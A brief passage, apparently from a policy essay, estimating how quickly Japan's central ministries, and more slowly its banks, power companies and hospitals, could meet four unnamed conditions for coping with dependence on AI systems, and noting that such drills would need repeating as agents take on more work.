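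Japan could probably meet all four conditions for its central ministries within a year or two, before Noetra's own cluster opens in June 2028. Banks, power companies and hospitals would take longer, because each has to find out which of its systems depend on AI. More of those systems will depend on it as they give more work to agents, so the government would have to repeat the drills regularly.
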